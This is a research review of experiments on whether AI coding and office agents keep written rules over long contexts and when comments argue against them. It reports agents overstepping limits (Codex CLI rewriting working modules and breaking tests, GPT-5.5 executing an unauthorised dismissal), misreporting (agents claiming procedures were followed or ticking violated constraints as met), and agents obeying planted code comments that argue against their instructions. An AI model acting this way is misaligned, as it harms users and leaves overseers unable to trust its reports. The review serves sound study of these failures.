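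Xu and Wu wrote 40 small Python projects for the test. Each had three to eight working modules that passed their tests, an instruction file, and a feature for the agent to add. Adding the feature required four or five choices, each between two conventions, such as print or logging. In every project, the existing code consistently used one convention and the instruction file specified the other. Across the projects, each convention was sometimes the one in the code and sometimes the one in the instruction file, so any preference a model had for a convention could not favor either outcome. The feature requests did not mention conventions. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol each did every project twice with one extra sentence in the user's personal instruction file and twice without it, for a total of 320 runs.

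Without the sentence, 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) matched the outdated file and 4.2% matched the code, even though the agents had read the code. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, but 86.2% of its choices in those runs still followed the file. In one reply, it described the existing modules as going against CLAUDE.md, as if the code were at fault.

Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 replies. In 20 runs it went beyond the request and rewrote existing modules to match AGENTS.md, removing a median of 198 lines from 9 files. When Xu and Wu restored the projects' original tests, those tests failed in 17 of the 20 runs. In one project the agent had replaced a type definition with plain text constants to follow AGENTS.md, and the tests could no longer import the type.

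The agents strictly obeyed the higher-ranked source, which was a mistake here. A score that counted only departures from the instruction file would have rated them as excellent, including the ones that broke working code. However, when handling money and configuration, Claude Code followed the outdated line in fewer than half of its choices. Perhaps the harm from a wrong convention is easier to see in those areas, but the experiment doesn't test that.

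The extra sentence told the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagreed, and to report each inconsistency. With it, 91.4% of choices matched the code. Claude Code had matched the code in only 7.5% of its choices without the sentence and did so in 94.4% with it, while Codex CLI went from 0.8% to 88.3%. The rewrites stopped, both agents reported conflicts in all 160 runs, and the share of runs that passed the tests rose from 89.4% to 100%.

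Xu and Wu attribute the original behavior to the instruction hierarchy, since the file arrives as an instruction and the code only as tool output. This is plausible, but they never put the same sentence in a code comment or a README, where it would have had a lower rank. Claude Code also introduces the file with a notice that its contents override default behavior, but the notice can't be the whole cause, because Codex CLI adds none and followed the file even more often. Position may also have mattered, since both agents place the user's personal file ahead of the project file in the same message, and the models Laddha and colleagues tested usually followed the first of two conflicting lines in a message. It remains unclear whether the sentence worked because of its rank, its position or its clear wording.

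A protected-file rule differs from the lines in this experiment. Xu and Wu distinguish rules, such as "Run the tests before you commit", from descriptions phrased as commands, such as "We use print for progress messages." An agent can check a description against the code, but not a rule like "Do not edit config/limits.yaml", because no state of the code would show that the team still wants the freeze. Some rules also contain a claim that the agent can verify, such as "Do not edit this file, it is generated." If the generator no longer exists, the reason for the rule is gone, but the rule still applies. A blanket instruction to favor code over documentation might lead an agent to treat a comment about the freeze as more authoritative than the rule.

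### Whether a good argument should ever be enough

Some developers and researchers want models to follow a rule however good the case against it looks. *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) includes an unusually explicit version of this requirement. In its method, a model writes and grades its own training tasks from a document that describes how it should behave. The paper compares several versions of that document, one of which consists almost entirely of rules, most of them taken from earlier work by Li and colleagues. If the model meets an argument for breaking a rule that it finds compelling or can't immediately refute, "this does not constitute grounds for violation." It should keep complying and, if possible, pass the argument on to the people responsible. A user's or operator's reason for going beyond sanctioned limits is not authorization either. The rules also exclude the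 most common excuses: the violation is small or temporary, the rule did not foresee this situation, or somebody will probably relax it soon.

By these standards, the reason given in the upload module's comment would not justify the edit.

SIGMA's main run used a version that gives explanations instead of long lists of rules, and those explanations are the best argument for keeping firm lines. A model may have flawed values without being able to tell. It often lacks context that would explain an odd-looking instruction, it can't always check what it reads, and some of what it reads may come from people trying to manipulate it. A plausible chain of reasoning can therefore lead it to a harmful act, so a very persuasive argument for crossing a firm line should make it more suspicious.

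There is a good case on the other side, and SIGMA's documents contain much of it. They describe needless refusal as a failure that does real harm, and instruct the model to consider a request's purpose instead of fixating on its wording. The researchers' results also support this case. Training a model with only the safety chapters reduced its misbehavior on their tests the most, but lowered its score on harmless tool-using tasks from 76.6 to 66.8. The rule-based and explanatory documents performed about equally well, so the experiment doesn't settle whether firm rules or explained values work better. It also measured behaviors such as blackmail and compliance with harmful requests, which are very different from breaking an everyday rule about a file.

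The outdated instruction files are the strongest evidence for flexibility, because an agent that never lets evidence in the code override its instructions will go on writing print statements until a person corrects the file. Claude Code complied and reported the conflict, which is close to what the rule-based document prescribes. Codex CLI's rewrites, however, violate another of the document's rules, which is to leave working code alone when the request doesn't call for changes.

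Some of the disagreement is about probabilities and costs. Let p be the chance that the freeze on limits.yaml has really ended, C the cost of a wrong edit, and c the cost of stopping to ask. Editing is the better choice only if

(1 − p) × C < c, or p > 1 − c/C.

If a wrong edit is 50 times as bad as asking a question, the agent should edit only if the probability p that the freeze has ended is above 98%. Suppose p starts at 50%, and a comment like the one in the upload module is four times as likely to exist if the freeze has ended as if it has not. The comment raises the odds from 1:1 to 4:1 and p to 80%, so it is good evidence but not nearly enough. If nobody can answer until Monday and review would catch a mistake, asking might be half as bad as a wrong edit. The threshold is then 50%, and the edit is justified.

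A defender of firm rules can accept the formula and still object to letting the agent apply it, because the agent has to estimate p and its estimate is in doubt. An agent focused on finishing the task will find arguments for editing the file whether or not the freeze has ended, and arguments that turn up equally often in both cases should not change p. The agent also has to guess C, which the team that wrote the rule probably knew more about. These problems favor asking before editing a protected file. They are a weaker reason to ask about a line on print statements, where the agent can inspect dozens of modules and a wrong guess does little harm.

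Teams can settle some of these cases in advance. Xu and Wu's sentence worked because it specified which source the agents should trust when two conflicted, though it didn't make them better at judging arguments. A protected-file rule can likewise name the person who may lift it, so that an agent knows whose confirmation to look for when it reads in a comment that the freeze is over.

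## Experiments on length without a counter-argument

Models often follow a rule less reliably as the context grows, even when nothing in it argues against the rule. Some models barely change, though, and the kind of text in the context often matters more than the amount. Most of these experiments tested formatting rules in contexts much shorter than those of a long coding session.

### Finding a fact and keeping a rule

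Early work on long contexts tested whether models could find facts in them. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) found that models answered questions best when the relevant passage was near the start or end of the context, and worst when it was in the middle. In *Context Rot* (2025), researchers at the company Chroma tested 18 models on contexts of 10,000 to 500,000 tokens, and none retrieved facts reliably across its full advertised context length.

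Newer models do better, but they still have a limit. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked models about an invented universe of 8,780 solar systems, guilds and creatures, so that no model could know the answers from training. Recall stayed nearly perfect up to roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, then fell sharply. Near their context limits, models usually declined to answer. No model made up a fact in response to any of the 5,760 questions about facts missing from the text.

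Following a standing rule differs from answering a question about a fact, because the agent gets no question pointing it to the rule when the rule applies. An agent about to write a bulleted list has to think of the ban on bullets unprompted every time. Being able to recall the rule isn't enough either, since Kruthof's models could restate the constraints they were breaking. A protected-file rule is probably easier to keep than a ban on bullets in one respect, because the file's name appears both in the rule and in the command that would break it.

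### Prohibitions and requirements in a growing conversation

Gamage's experiment is the most direct test of whether models stop following rules as a conversation gets longer. In each trial, a model used tools that returned fixed results to investigate a cache timeout in an invented web application. In the second turn, it opened a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three required it to begin each reply with a status label, end it with an audit tag, and include the incident number. The other five prohibited bullet points, headers, code blocks, the first person and the word "however".

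In the next three turns the user asked for specific investigations, and after that only told the model to continue. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, depending on the trial, the user asked for a detailed report on the incident, and a program checked that reply against all eight rules. Nobody in the conversation questioned the rules.

Gamage ran three versions of the experiment. The control added nothing to the context. The second version added 20 definitions of cloud-infrastructure tools that the model did not need, about 10,000 tokens in total. The third used definitions of monitoring tools instead, which had a similar structure but no cloud content. Gamage ran 4,416 trials across 12 models, usually 30 for each combination of model, version and turn.

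The table gives the compliance of one model, Mistral Large 3, in the control version, in percent.

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bullet points | 73 | 53 | 37 | 33 | 27 | 20 |
| No code blocks | 100 | 93 | 73 | 77 | 80 | 53 |
| No headers | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 97 | 87 |
| No "however" | 100 | 90 | 97 | 97 | 93 | 100 |
| No first person | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
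| Include incident number | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

By turn 16 the model was breaking the ban on bullet points in two thirds of its reports, but it still included the incident number in all of them. Gamage's conclusion that prohibitions decay and requirements persist is too broad, because the table shows that compliance fell steeply for two prohibitions but stayed at 87% or higher for three others.

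Gamage recorded results for each rule in four models, and the pattern varied among them. Qwen 3.5 followed the ban on bullets in 60% of control trials at turn 5 and 10% at turn 25, but it also left out the required audit tag in more than half of its reports at every depth. Nemotron 120B's compliance with the bullet rule rose and fell without a clear trend. Gemma 4 31B broke no rule in 178 control trials and only two in 185 trials with the cloud tools, and Gamage does not know why.

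For the remaining eight models, Gamage reports only the share of trials in which the model broke at least one rule. Across all 12 models in the control version, that share was higher at turn 25 than at turn 5 in seven, lower in three and unchanged in two. It rose from 23% to 70% in Claude 3 Haiku and from 3% to 47% in Llama 3.3 70B. It fell from 10% to 3% in GPT-4.1, and GPT-4o mini broke a rule in every trial at every depth. Rule-breaking usually increased with length, but a team could not have predicted the result for its own model from the results for the others.

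### Why the bullets came back

Gamage attributes the decay to attention, the mechanism by which a model weights earlier text when it produces the next token. As the conversation grows, the policy file becomes a smaller share of that text and has less influence. Requirements are easier to keep following because the model's recent replies contain the status label and the incident number, so it can continue the pattern, while replies that obey a prohibition contain no such pattern.

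This may be right, but Gamage did not measure attention, since commercial services don't expose it. Gamage tested length directly only in the version with monitoring tools, which ran on two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Neither is among the four with results for each rule. The monitoring definitions were more than a quarter longer than the cloud definitions but caused fewer failures. Gamage estimated that length alone explained 38% of the extra failures in Gemini and none in Llama, and that the rest came from the subject matter of the cloud definitions.

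Gamage also ran a regression in which total tokens predicted failure and turn number did not improve the prediction. This result fits poorly with the control, and Gamage writes in the ICML abstract that token volume alone does not drive the effect. The token counts presumably include the cloud definitions, so the regression may partly reflect the effect of their content.

The idea that added tools push the policy out of reach has another problem. In the Qwen and gpt-oss models that Laddha and colleagues tested, tool definitions are part of the system message at the start of the context. If the same holds for Gamage's models, the extra definitions came before the policy file and added no text between the policy and the final report.

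The contexts peaked at about 35,000 tokens, which a coding agent can reach by opening a handful of large files. The ban on bullet points also differs from a protected-file rule because it goes against a strong habit. Mistral Large 3 used bullet points in 27% of reports at turn 5, three turns after reading the ban, and asking for a detailed report encourages their use. An agent has no similar habit of editing config/limits.yaml. Gamage acknowledges that nobody has checked whether compliance declines at the same rate for rules with real consequences.

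Gamage proposes a practical limit called the safe turn depth, the turn at which compliance with the bullet rule drops below 50% when the cloud tools are present. The estimates are 10.6 turns for Mistral Large 3 and 7.1 for Qwen 3.5. The term overstates the safety of that depth, since about half the replies there break the rule. The Qwen estimate also seems to come from the wrong trials. It matches the control version, whereas with the cloud tools present, Qwen kept the rule in at most 13% of trials at every depth, including turn 5.

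Gamage recommends repeating the prohibitions before the conversation reaches that depth. Gamage states that this restores compliance but does not report testing it.

### The pattern of earlier replies

Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026) did test repetition, along with the idea that models copy their own earlier behavior. For *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, they built a benchmark called VerIFY from 28 rules that a program can check. Some are about style, such as starting each reply with a given word. The rest, labeled security and alignment, are mostly prohibitions, such as never using the word "hate" or never revealing a password. The researchers stated the rule in the first user message, then inserted ready-made exchanges before a final question, for totals of 10, 25 or 50 turns.

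They also edited the model's earlier replies in those exchanges. In one version every reply followed the rule, in another every reply broke it, and in a third they left the replies unchanged. The table gives the percentage of Llama 3 70B's final answers that followed the rule when the filler was questions and answers.

| Earlier replies | 10 turns | 25 turns | 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| All followed the rule | 83 | 82 | 78 |
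| Unedited | 63 | 53 | 49 |
| All broke the rule | 59 | 31 | 16 |

Length alone lowered this model's score by about 6 points when its history was clean and 43 points when its history was full of violations. The longest of these conversations had fewer than 5,000 tokens, so it is very unlikely that the model failed because it ran out of context. It was mostly continuing the pattern in its earlier replies.

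The results also fit Gamage's account of the contrast between requirements and prohibitions. When all earlier replies followed the rule, compliance with style rules fell only from 91% at 10 turns to 88% at 50, while compliance with the security and alignment rules fell from 77% to 68%. The second drop is worse than it looks, because many replies pass those checks without being told the rule. A reply about photosynthesis, for example, rarely contains a forbidden word, and about 60% of final answers passed when nobody had stated the rule. Over that baseline, stating the rule raised compliance by 19 points at 10 turns and 7 points at 50.

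With unedited replies, the order reversed. Such replies ignore style rules and keep most prohibitions by accident, so the history pulled the model away from the style rules, and its compliance with them fell from 45% to 28%. Which kind of rule the model keeps following therefore depends on what the history contains. In the limits.yaml case, hundreds of edits to other files give no example of either following or breaking the rule. One earlier edit to limits.yaml, perhaps one the developer allowed as an exception, would be an example of breaking it, and the model might copy that example in later turns.

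Repeating the rule in every user message raised Llama 3 70B's compliance at 50 turns by 8 to 15 points, depending on the history. That is useful, but small compared with the 61-point gap between the clean history and the bad one. In a separate test, Robinette and colleagues inserted a single violation shortly before the final question and repeated the rule whenever a later reply broke it. At 50 turns, the repetition raised compliance by 4 to 7 points in three of the four models. In Gemma 2 27B it raised compliance from 32% to 76%, but the 32% is suspicious because the same model scored higher, 43%, when all 49 earlier replies broke the rule.

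All four models are old and fairly small, and the researchers put every rule in a user message, not a system message. The placement is less of a drawback for coding agents, since Claude Code also delivers CLAUDE.md in a user message.

### Hundreds of thousands of tokens

Hadeliya and colleagues tested much longer contexts, but they measured how often tool-using agents refused to carry out harmful tasks from a benchmark called AgentHarm. Models learn to refuse mostly in training, so the experiment did not test whether agents keep following a rule written in the context.

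With 200,000 tokens of random filler, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to nearly 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%, but it is unclear how far, because the abstract gives about 10% at 200,000 tokens and the results section describes the rate as halved. GPT-5 refused often at every length tested. DeepSeek-V3.1's refusal rate was fairly stable until the context approached its limit, then jumped.

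Neither the rise nor the fall in refusals clearly reflects a change in safety. GPT-4.1-nano also did worse on harmless tasks as the filler grew, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered many of its refusals. Grok 4 Fast refused less at lengths where it could no longer complete harmless tasks at all. At 800,000 tokens, the longest context in the study, GPT-4.1-nano refused less than at 200,000 but performed its tasks even worse. Because the models' behavior changed in several ways at once, a drop in refusals may just mean that the agent no longer understood the request.

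### Real coding sessions as history

*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used real sessions instead of random tokens. Developers donated 57 sessions from Claude Code and Codex, with 28 to 2,484 user turns each. Like Kruthof, the researchers asked each question in a copy of the conversation, taken at various points in a session. For comparison, they asked the same model the same question after meaningless filler of the same length and turn structure.

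The main questions were about the model itself, such as its favorite programming language. Models tended to answer that they had no preferences after the filler, but were more likely to name a favorite after real coding history. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the usual assistant manner. In one session of 9,643 agent steps, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real history than after the filler.

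This drift was often present at the earliest point Ding and colleagues measured and stayed about the same afterwards, rather than building up with length. Compaction neither removed it nor made it reliably worse. Shuffled history and history from unrelated sessions had comparable effects, which suggests that coding content in general changes how a model talks. However, the study provides little evidence about length itself, because the filler was about 30,000 characters (roughly 7,500 tokens), so the later measurements presumably did not involve much longer contexts than the early ones.

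In a further test, closer to rule-keeping, the researchers asked for one shell command with no introduction or formatting, and a program checked the answer. Without tools, models with real coding history broke this format more often and wrote longer answers. The instruction was in the last message, so its distance from the answer cannot explain the failures. The history seems to have set a style that competed with the new instruction. Ding and colleagues also found that models made more accurate tool calls when they continued the same task after real history, and they credit the useful information in that history.

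A friendlier tone is very different from editing a frozen file, but a test with only meaningless filler would not have detected the change in tone.

### Long rulebooks

A long instruction file can make a context long by itself. McMillan tested instruction files of 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines, all with the marker rule at the top, and agents added the marker to 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7% and 64.0% of functions. A Bayesian analysis found the data about ten times as likely if file length had no effect as if it had one. The evidence on the rule's position in the file is weaker, ruling out differences of more than about 6 points but not smaller ones. McMillan estimates that a 250-line file is only two to three thousand tokens.

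The task made a much bigger difference. Agents marked 84.4% of functions when they built a button component, 71.3% when they built an analytics page and 45.1% when they reworked an existing sidebar. The last two tasks involved similar numbers of functions, but the sidebar was the only task that mainly changed existing code. The functions already there had no marker, so they may have had the same effect as the rule-breaking replies in VerIFY. McMillan cautions that one pair of tasks can't show this, because the tasks differ in other ways too.

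Data from real projects also suggest that the rule and the task are important factors. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, checked 6,541 commits by coding agents in 268 repositories against the instruction files that applied to them. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but there was a sharp split between instructions they followed consistently and ones they never followed. Context length is unlikely to cause such a split, since it should weaken all the rules in a file to some degree.

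A file can also contain too many rules. Eliav gave models 10 to 160 simple rules at once, such as words to include or avoid. With 80 or more rules, no model ever satisfied all of them in one reply. But small error rates compound. A model that follows each rule 95% of the time would satisfy all 80 in only about 1.7% of replies, and Eliav ran 20 trials per condition. The result shows that perfect obedience to a long list is rare, but it is weak evidence of how reliably models follow any single rule in the list.

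Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026), in *HANDBOOK.md*, tested agents with long rulebooks on 65 realistic office tasks set in ten invented companies. An agent gets a short request, such as handling the day's email according to the company handbook, and must find and open the handbook itself. The handbooks run from 20 to 124 pages, or about 8,000 to 79,000 tokens. Details such as who may approve a payment differ from task to task, so a model can't rely on a version it has seen before. Programs then check the files, mailbox and calendar against an average of 12.7 criteria, and a run passes only if it meets all of them. About 28% of the criteria concern things the agent must not have done.

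Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting did best of the 30 configurations, passing 36.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 23.5% at its highest setting. These rates are low partly because a run had to meet every criterion to pass. If the criteria were independent, a model that met each one about 92% of the time would pass 36% of runs. Allowing one miss raised Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate from 21.9% to about 46%. But the missed criterion was often an approval or a stop condition, and a protected-file rule is that kind of control.

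Some failures involved no opposing argument. One handbook required lab results from the last six months before a request could go to an insurer. The result on file was one day too old, and its date was in the file name. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent the request without opening the file, then reported that it had processed the case strictly according to the procedure. In another task, Claude Opus 4.8 checked who had approved a $7,500 item. The approver was the junior analyst who had spent the money, but the model confused the analyst with the financial controller in its reasoning and cleared the item.

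Other failures involved conflicts of authority inside a long context. In one case, a handbook allowed only two named people to order a dismissal, but a vice president who was not one of them gave the order. GPT-5.5 carried it out in every run that Panavas and colleagues examined. In one of those runs, it searched for the required authorization, found none and went ahead anyway. Some tasks tested the opposite mistake. In one, the handbook's author changed a procedure by email and the request said that the author's emails took priority, so an agent that stuck to the handbook failed.

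Panavas and colleagues did not run the same tasks with shorter handbooks, or with the relevant rule repeated near the decision, so their design can't support their conclusion that a handbook's influence "decays with distance" over turns and tool calls. The agents might have failed just as often with a two-page summary. The failing agents usually found the handbook and cited the sections they had violated, which looks more like misapplying a rule than forgetting it.

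### Tokens or steps

Long sessions have more tokens and more steps, which could harm performance in different ways. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) separates their effects on task success. Agents worked through chains of 2 to 32 dependent steps with an ordinary history, a compressed history or extra padding. Each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 with the ordinary history and 0.67 with padding, a difference that chance could easily explain. With the compressed history the factor was 0.50, so shortening the context made the decline steeper.

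The paper concludes that the number of steps drives the decline and context length does not. This holds for the rate of decline, but agents with padding still did worse than agents without it at every chain length, so the extra text did some harm. In Gamage's regression, by contrast, tokens predicted failure and turns added nothing to the prediction. The results are compatible because most of Gamage's turns were requests to continue, so an error in one did not spoil the next, as it does in a chain of dependent decisions.

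McMillan's sessions were short, with a median of 14 turns, but they show in more detail how compliance changes while an agent works. In runs where the agent missed the marker at least once, the first miss typically came at the fourth function. After that, agents still marked 55% of functions. The decline was mostly in component files. On the analytics page, agents marked 98% of the component-file functions written first to third, 66% of those written fourth to fifteenth, and 14% of those written sixteenth to twenty-third. Compliance stayed high throughout in page and layout files, which suggests that growing context is not the whole explanation.

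### Current models and very long contexts

Models and context lengths have both moved quickly, and the studies cover different parts of the range.

| Study | Newest models tested | Longest text tested | What the longest condition measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinette and colleagues | Llama 3, Gemma 2 | about 4,900 tokens | Style rules and forbidden words |
| McMillan | Claude Opus 4.7 | 500-line instruction file | A marker comment in code |
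| Ding and colleagues | 23 models from ten organizations | about 30,000 characters | Assistant manner and answer format |
| Gamage | Qwen 3.5, Gemma 4 | about 35,000 tokens | Formatting rules |
| Panavas and colleagues | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | 79,000-token handbook | Office procedures |
| Eliav | Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 512,000 tokens | Recall of facts |
| Hadeliya and colleagues | GPT-5, Grok 4 Fast | 800,000 tokens, one model only | Refusals and task success |

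The results most relevant to rule-keeping by recent models are those of Panavas and colleagues, from July 2026, but the models they tested are older than Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, which Xu and Wu tested. None of the seven studies in the table checked whether a model kept a written rule at several hundred thousand tokens. At that length, they measured only fact recall and older models' refusals.

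*CTXAgent* (2026) comes closer to the missing experiment. Its sessions mix programming exercises with standing rules over 101 to 115 turns, and some runs give the agent a window of one million tokens, although a session need not fill it. One rule is to end every reply with a line containing a reference code, and a program checks each later reply for it. According to Gamage's and Robinette's results, this kind of rule is easy to keep because every correct reply shows the model what the next one should look like. The freeze on limits.yaml would be a harder test, since an agent that obeys it leaves no example in the history to copy.

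## Experiments that combine counter-arguments with growing context

In real work, an agent's context usually grows along with the arguments in it, and several experiments reproduce this. They are the closest evidence on whether length and counter-arguments reinforce each other, but none used a protected-file rule, and most increased the pressure and the amount of text at the same time.

### Pressure on a trading agent

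Arike and colleagues first used this approach in a simulation where an AI agent managed a stock portfolio. The system prompt gave the agent a goal, such as minimizing the emissions of the companies it invested in, and later messages pushed it toward profit. Most were emails from dissatisfied stakeholders or news about successful competitors, and none told the agent to change its goal. The drift score is the drop in the share of the budget invested in line with the goal, compared with a run without pressure, on a scale from 0 (no drift) to 1. When the prompt only stated the goal, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored between 0.25 and 0.93. The drift nearly disappeared when the prompt added that this was the agent's "one and only goal".

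A second set of runs added the hostile messages to the test in which agents had to return to their main goal after pursuing a temporary one for up to 64 steps. The messages made the drift worse in three of the four models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted even after more than 90,000 tokens. But the text that lengthened the context was a record of the agent pursuing the wrong goal, so longer contexts also contained more examples of the wrong behavior.

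Newer models seem better at resisting direct pressure, but bad examples in their context can still easily mislead them. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a follow-up in the same trading simulation, most of the recent models kept to their goal under direct pressure, but many drifted when their context contained the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted. How well a model followed the instruction hierarchy poorly predicted whether it would resist drifting. Short conflict tests, such as the one in which Geng and colleagues set system messages against user messages, may therefore be a weak guide to behavior in long sessions.

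### Comments that argue against AGENTS.md

Saebo and colleagues applied the method to programming using OpenCode, an open-source coding agent that places the contents of AGENTS.md in the system prompt. In each run, the agent got 12 requests in random order, each to add functionality to a particular file. AGENTS.md contained a rule that favored one value over another, and every task forced the agent to either follow the rule or break it.

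| Values in conflict | Rule favoring the first value | Rule favoring the second value |
|---|---|---|
| Utility and privacy | Send raw user records | Anonymize all user records |
| Convenience and security | Write the service passwords into the source code | Never write them into the source code |
| Efficiency and security | Reuse the cached login | Check the login token again before sensitive operations |

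The researchers tested each rule with and without comments arguing for the opposite value, which gave four experiments for each pair of rules. They ran each experiment ten times with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, totaling 360 runs and 4,320 tasks.

Some of the comments stood above key functions, such as a note that accuracy had suffered when someone removed demographic data. The researchers put others at the top of the target file just before the agent worked on it, drawing them from a pool ranked by severity. In a mild one, a fellow developer mentioned that checking the login token added about 150 milliseconds to every call, then wrote "No pressure". In a moderate one, a named security reviewer forbade hard-coded passwords. A severe one was a compliance notice reporting that outside auditors had found raw personal data and warning that violations would go to a vice president.

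A program then searched the new code for a telltale sign, such as the true or false value of a parameter called `anonymize`. The program left out tasks that the agent refused. As a second check, Gemini 3 Flash read the runs and marked only violations that the agent had openly planned.

GPT-5 mini drifted the most. When the rule was to reuse the cached login and the comments argued for security, Gemini found no planned violations at the first step but found them in all ten runs by step 9. The pattern search also reached 100% by then. By the Wilson formula, the true rate could be as low as 72%, but that would still be a very large rise from zero. GPT-5 mini almost always broke the rule to send raw records when the comments were present, and never without them.

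Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely broke a rule unless the comments were present. With them, it drifted toward privacy and ignored the password rule more often as the run went on, but its behavior hardly changed in the login experiment. In the privacy experiments, Grok Code Fast 1 openly planned violations only when the rule required anonymized records and the comments argued for raw ones. It told the user that it was exporting the records "without anonymization".

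The pattern search also found violations of the password rule in runs without hostile comments, and these became more frequent over time for GPT-5 mini and Grok. Gemini did not mark these violations as planned. The search counted any code that lacked the listed passwords as a violation, so a model that forgot the rule or implemented it badly would look the same as one that rejected it.

### Disobedience that looks like good judgment

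Most of the drift was toward privacy and security. An agent told to put passwords in source code has good reason to hesitate after reading a security reviewer's objection. Many developers would want it to, so the violation rate for that rule partly measures desirable behavior.

The raw-data rule is a harder case. According to AGENTS.md, the rule existed because later machine-learning work needed the complete records and a data-processing agreement authorized their use. An agent that anonymized the records anyway made them less useful because of a comment whose author it could not verify. It would have been better to tell the user about the conflict, as Claude Code did with outdated instruction files in Xu and Wu's experiment.

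For protected files, the direction of the drift suggests that an argument's appeal to a strong value matters more than its relevance. The comment that the freeze on limits.yaml ended with version 4.2 appeals to no strong value. A comment claiming that the current limit lets attackers crash the server, and that someone must lower it at once, would appeal to security. Saebo and colleagues warn that a malicious person with commit access could invent such a concern. Arike and colleagues noticed while designing their messages that the ones appealing to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty worked best. The same tendency could protect some files. An agent that reads "do not edit access.yaml, it controls who can log in" might resist arguments from convenience, but none of these experiments tested that.

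### What grew during the twelve tasks

Saebo and colleagues list accumulated context as one of three factors associated with drift, but their design can't separate the effect of context length from other changes during a run. By step 9, an agent had also finished eight tasks and read eight more sets of comments. It might have already broken the rule several times, which would have given it its own violations to copy. If the harsher notices tended to come later in a run, severity also increased along with context length.

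Haiku 4.5 almost never broke the rules in the runs without comments, which contained the same twelve tasks and nearly as much text, so text length alone doesn't explain the rise. Extra opportunities to break the rules don't explain it either, because the researchers scored every step separately. But the design leaves open whether one comment becomes more persuasive in a longer context or whether nine comments are more persuasive than one.

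Two small changes to the experiment would help separate the effect of the number of arguments from that of context length or completed work. In one version, the agent would do eight tasks without hostile comments, then see a single one in the ninth. In the other, it would see all nine comments in the first task. Many violations in the first version would suggest that length or completed work was the likely cause, while many in the second would suggest that it was the number of arguments.

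The codebases were small, as the researchers acknowledge, so even at the last step the context was probably far shorter than several hundred thousand tokens. They tested each rule on only three models, two of them lightweight versions of larger ones.

### Pressure from the user, with the length held steady

Kruthof's study of research proposals more cleanly separates the effect of pressure from the effect of the number of turns. The models worked under five to eight hard constraints, such as a budget or a minimum sample, and the system prompt told them to refuse any refinement that would break one. In the pressure condition, the user asked them over several turns to make the proposal more novel and publishable, strengthen it and add another component. In the control, the user only wrote "Continue." for the same number of turns.

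Pressure lowered adherence to the constraints by about a third of a point on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with the control. Human raters, who did not know which condition they were reading, found outright violations in 2 of 26 proposals written in a single turn, 3 of 14 from the control and 15 of 41 written under pressure. The control sample is too small to show whether the extra turns alone increased violations.

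The requests resemble those of a developer who keeps asking a coding agent for a faster upload module until the easiest improvement is in the frozen file. Unlike the counter-arguments about limits.yaml, none of them claimed that a constraint had lapsed or no longer mattered.

Kruthof had a judge score every turn for two models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4. Gemini's share of proposals that broke or stretched a constraint rose from 42.1% at the first turn to 78.9% at the second, then to 86.8% by the fifth. GPT-5.4's share never exceeded 21.1%. Most of Gemini's increase came after the first push, when the conversation was still short, so it is hard to attribute to the growing context.

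Average results don't show how each failure began. One brief excluded counties with fewer than 10,000 residents from a measles study. In its first proposal, before any pressure, Flash-Lite wrote the limit as 1,000 and marked the constraint as satisfied. It repeated the error in every later version, although it gave the correct figure when asked after the fifth turn to restate the constraints. A pressure experiment will count this as a failure under pressure, even though the model made the mistake at the start and never checked it again.

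A judge found 229 cases where a model had broken or stretched a constraint listed in its own final checklist. The model had marked the constraint as met in 223 of these cases and flagged it in none. Making the models restate the brief midway helped some of them. It reduced the share of non-compliant runs from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B, but only from 93.4% to 92.1% for Llama 3.3 70B.

Of the eight types of constraint, models broke or stretched prohibitions least often, in 2.5% of checks, compared with 19.8% for resource limits such as budgets. This is mildly encouraging for protected files. But a request to improve a proposal conflicts directly with a budget and only rarely with a ban. In the limits.yaml case, the forbidden edit is the quickest fix, so the model would be under more pressure to break the ban.

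### An odds ratio that settles very little

Kruthof concludes that context length does not explain the drift, and part of the evidence is solid. The models broke constraints without very long contexts. The longest conversations filled at most 6.3% of a model's context window, and average final contexts ranged from about 4,300 to 20,000 tokens depending on the model. The effect of pressure also stayed the same after a statistical adjustment for total tokens.

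The other part is a regression that predicts, among the runs under pressure, whether a model broke a constraint it could restate. The odds ratio for the logarithm of total tokens is 4.66, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 47.01. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, so the result is not statistically significant, but it is not evidence that total tokens have no effect.

If the logarithm is the natural one, as is usual, the odds ratio compares a run with another about 2.7 times as long. Suppose the shorter run has an even chance of a violation, so its odds are 1. The longer run's odds are then equal to the odds ratio, and its probability of a violation is

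OR / (1 + OR).

The best estimate gives 4.66/5.66, or 82%, with an interval from 32% to 98%. The data are therefore compatible with longer conversations being considerably safer, slightly riskier or almost certain to fail, but the best estimate is that they are much riskier.

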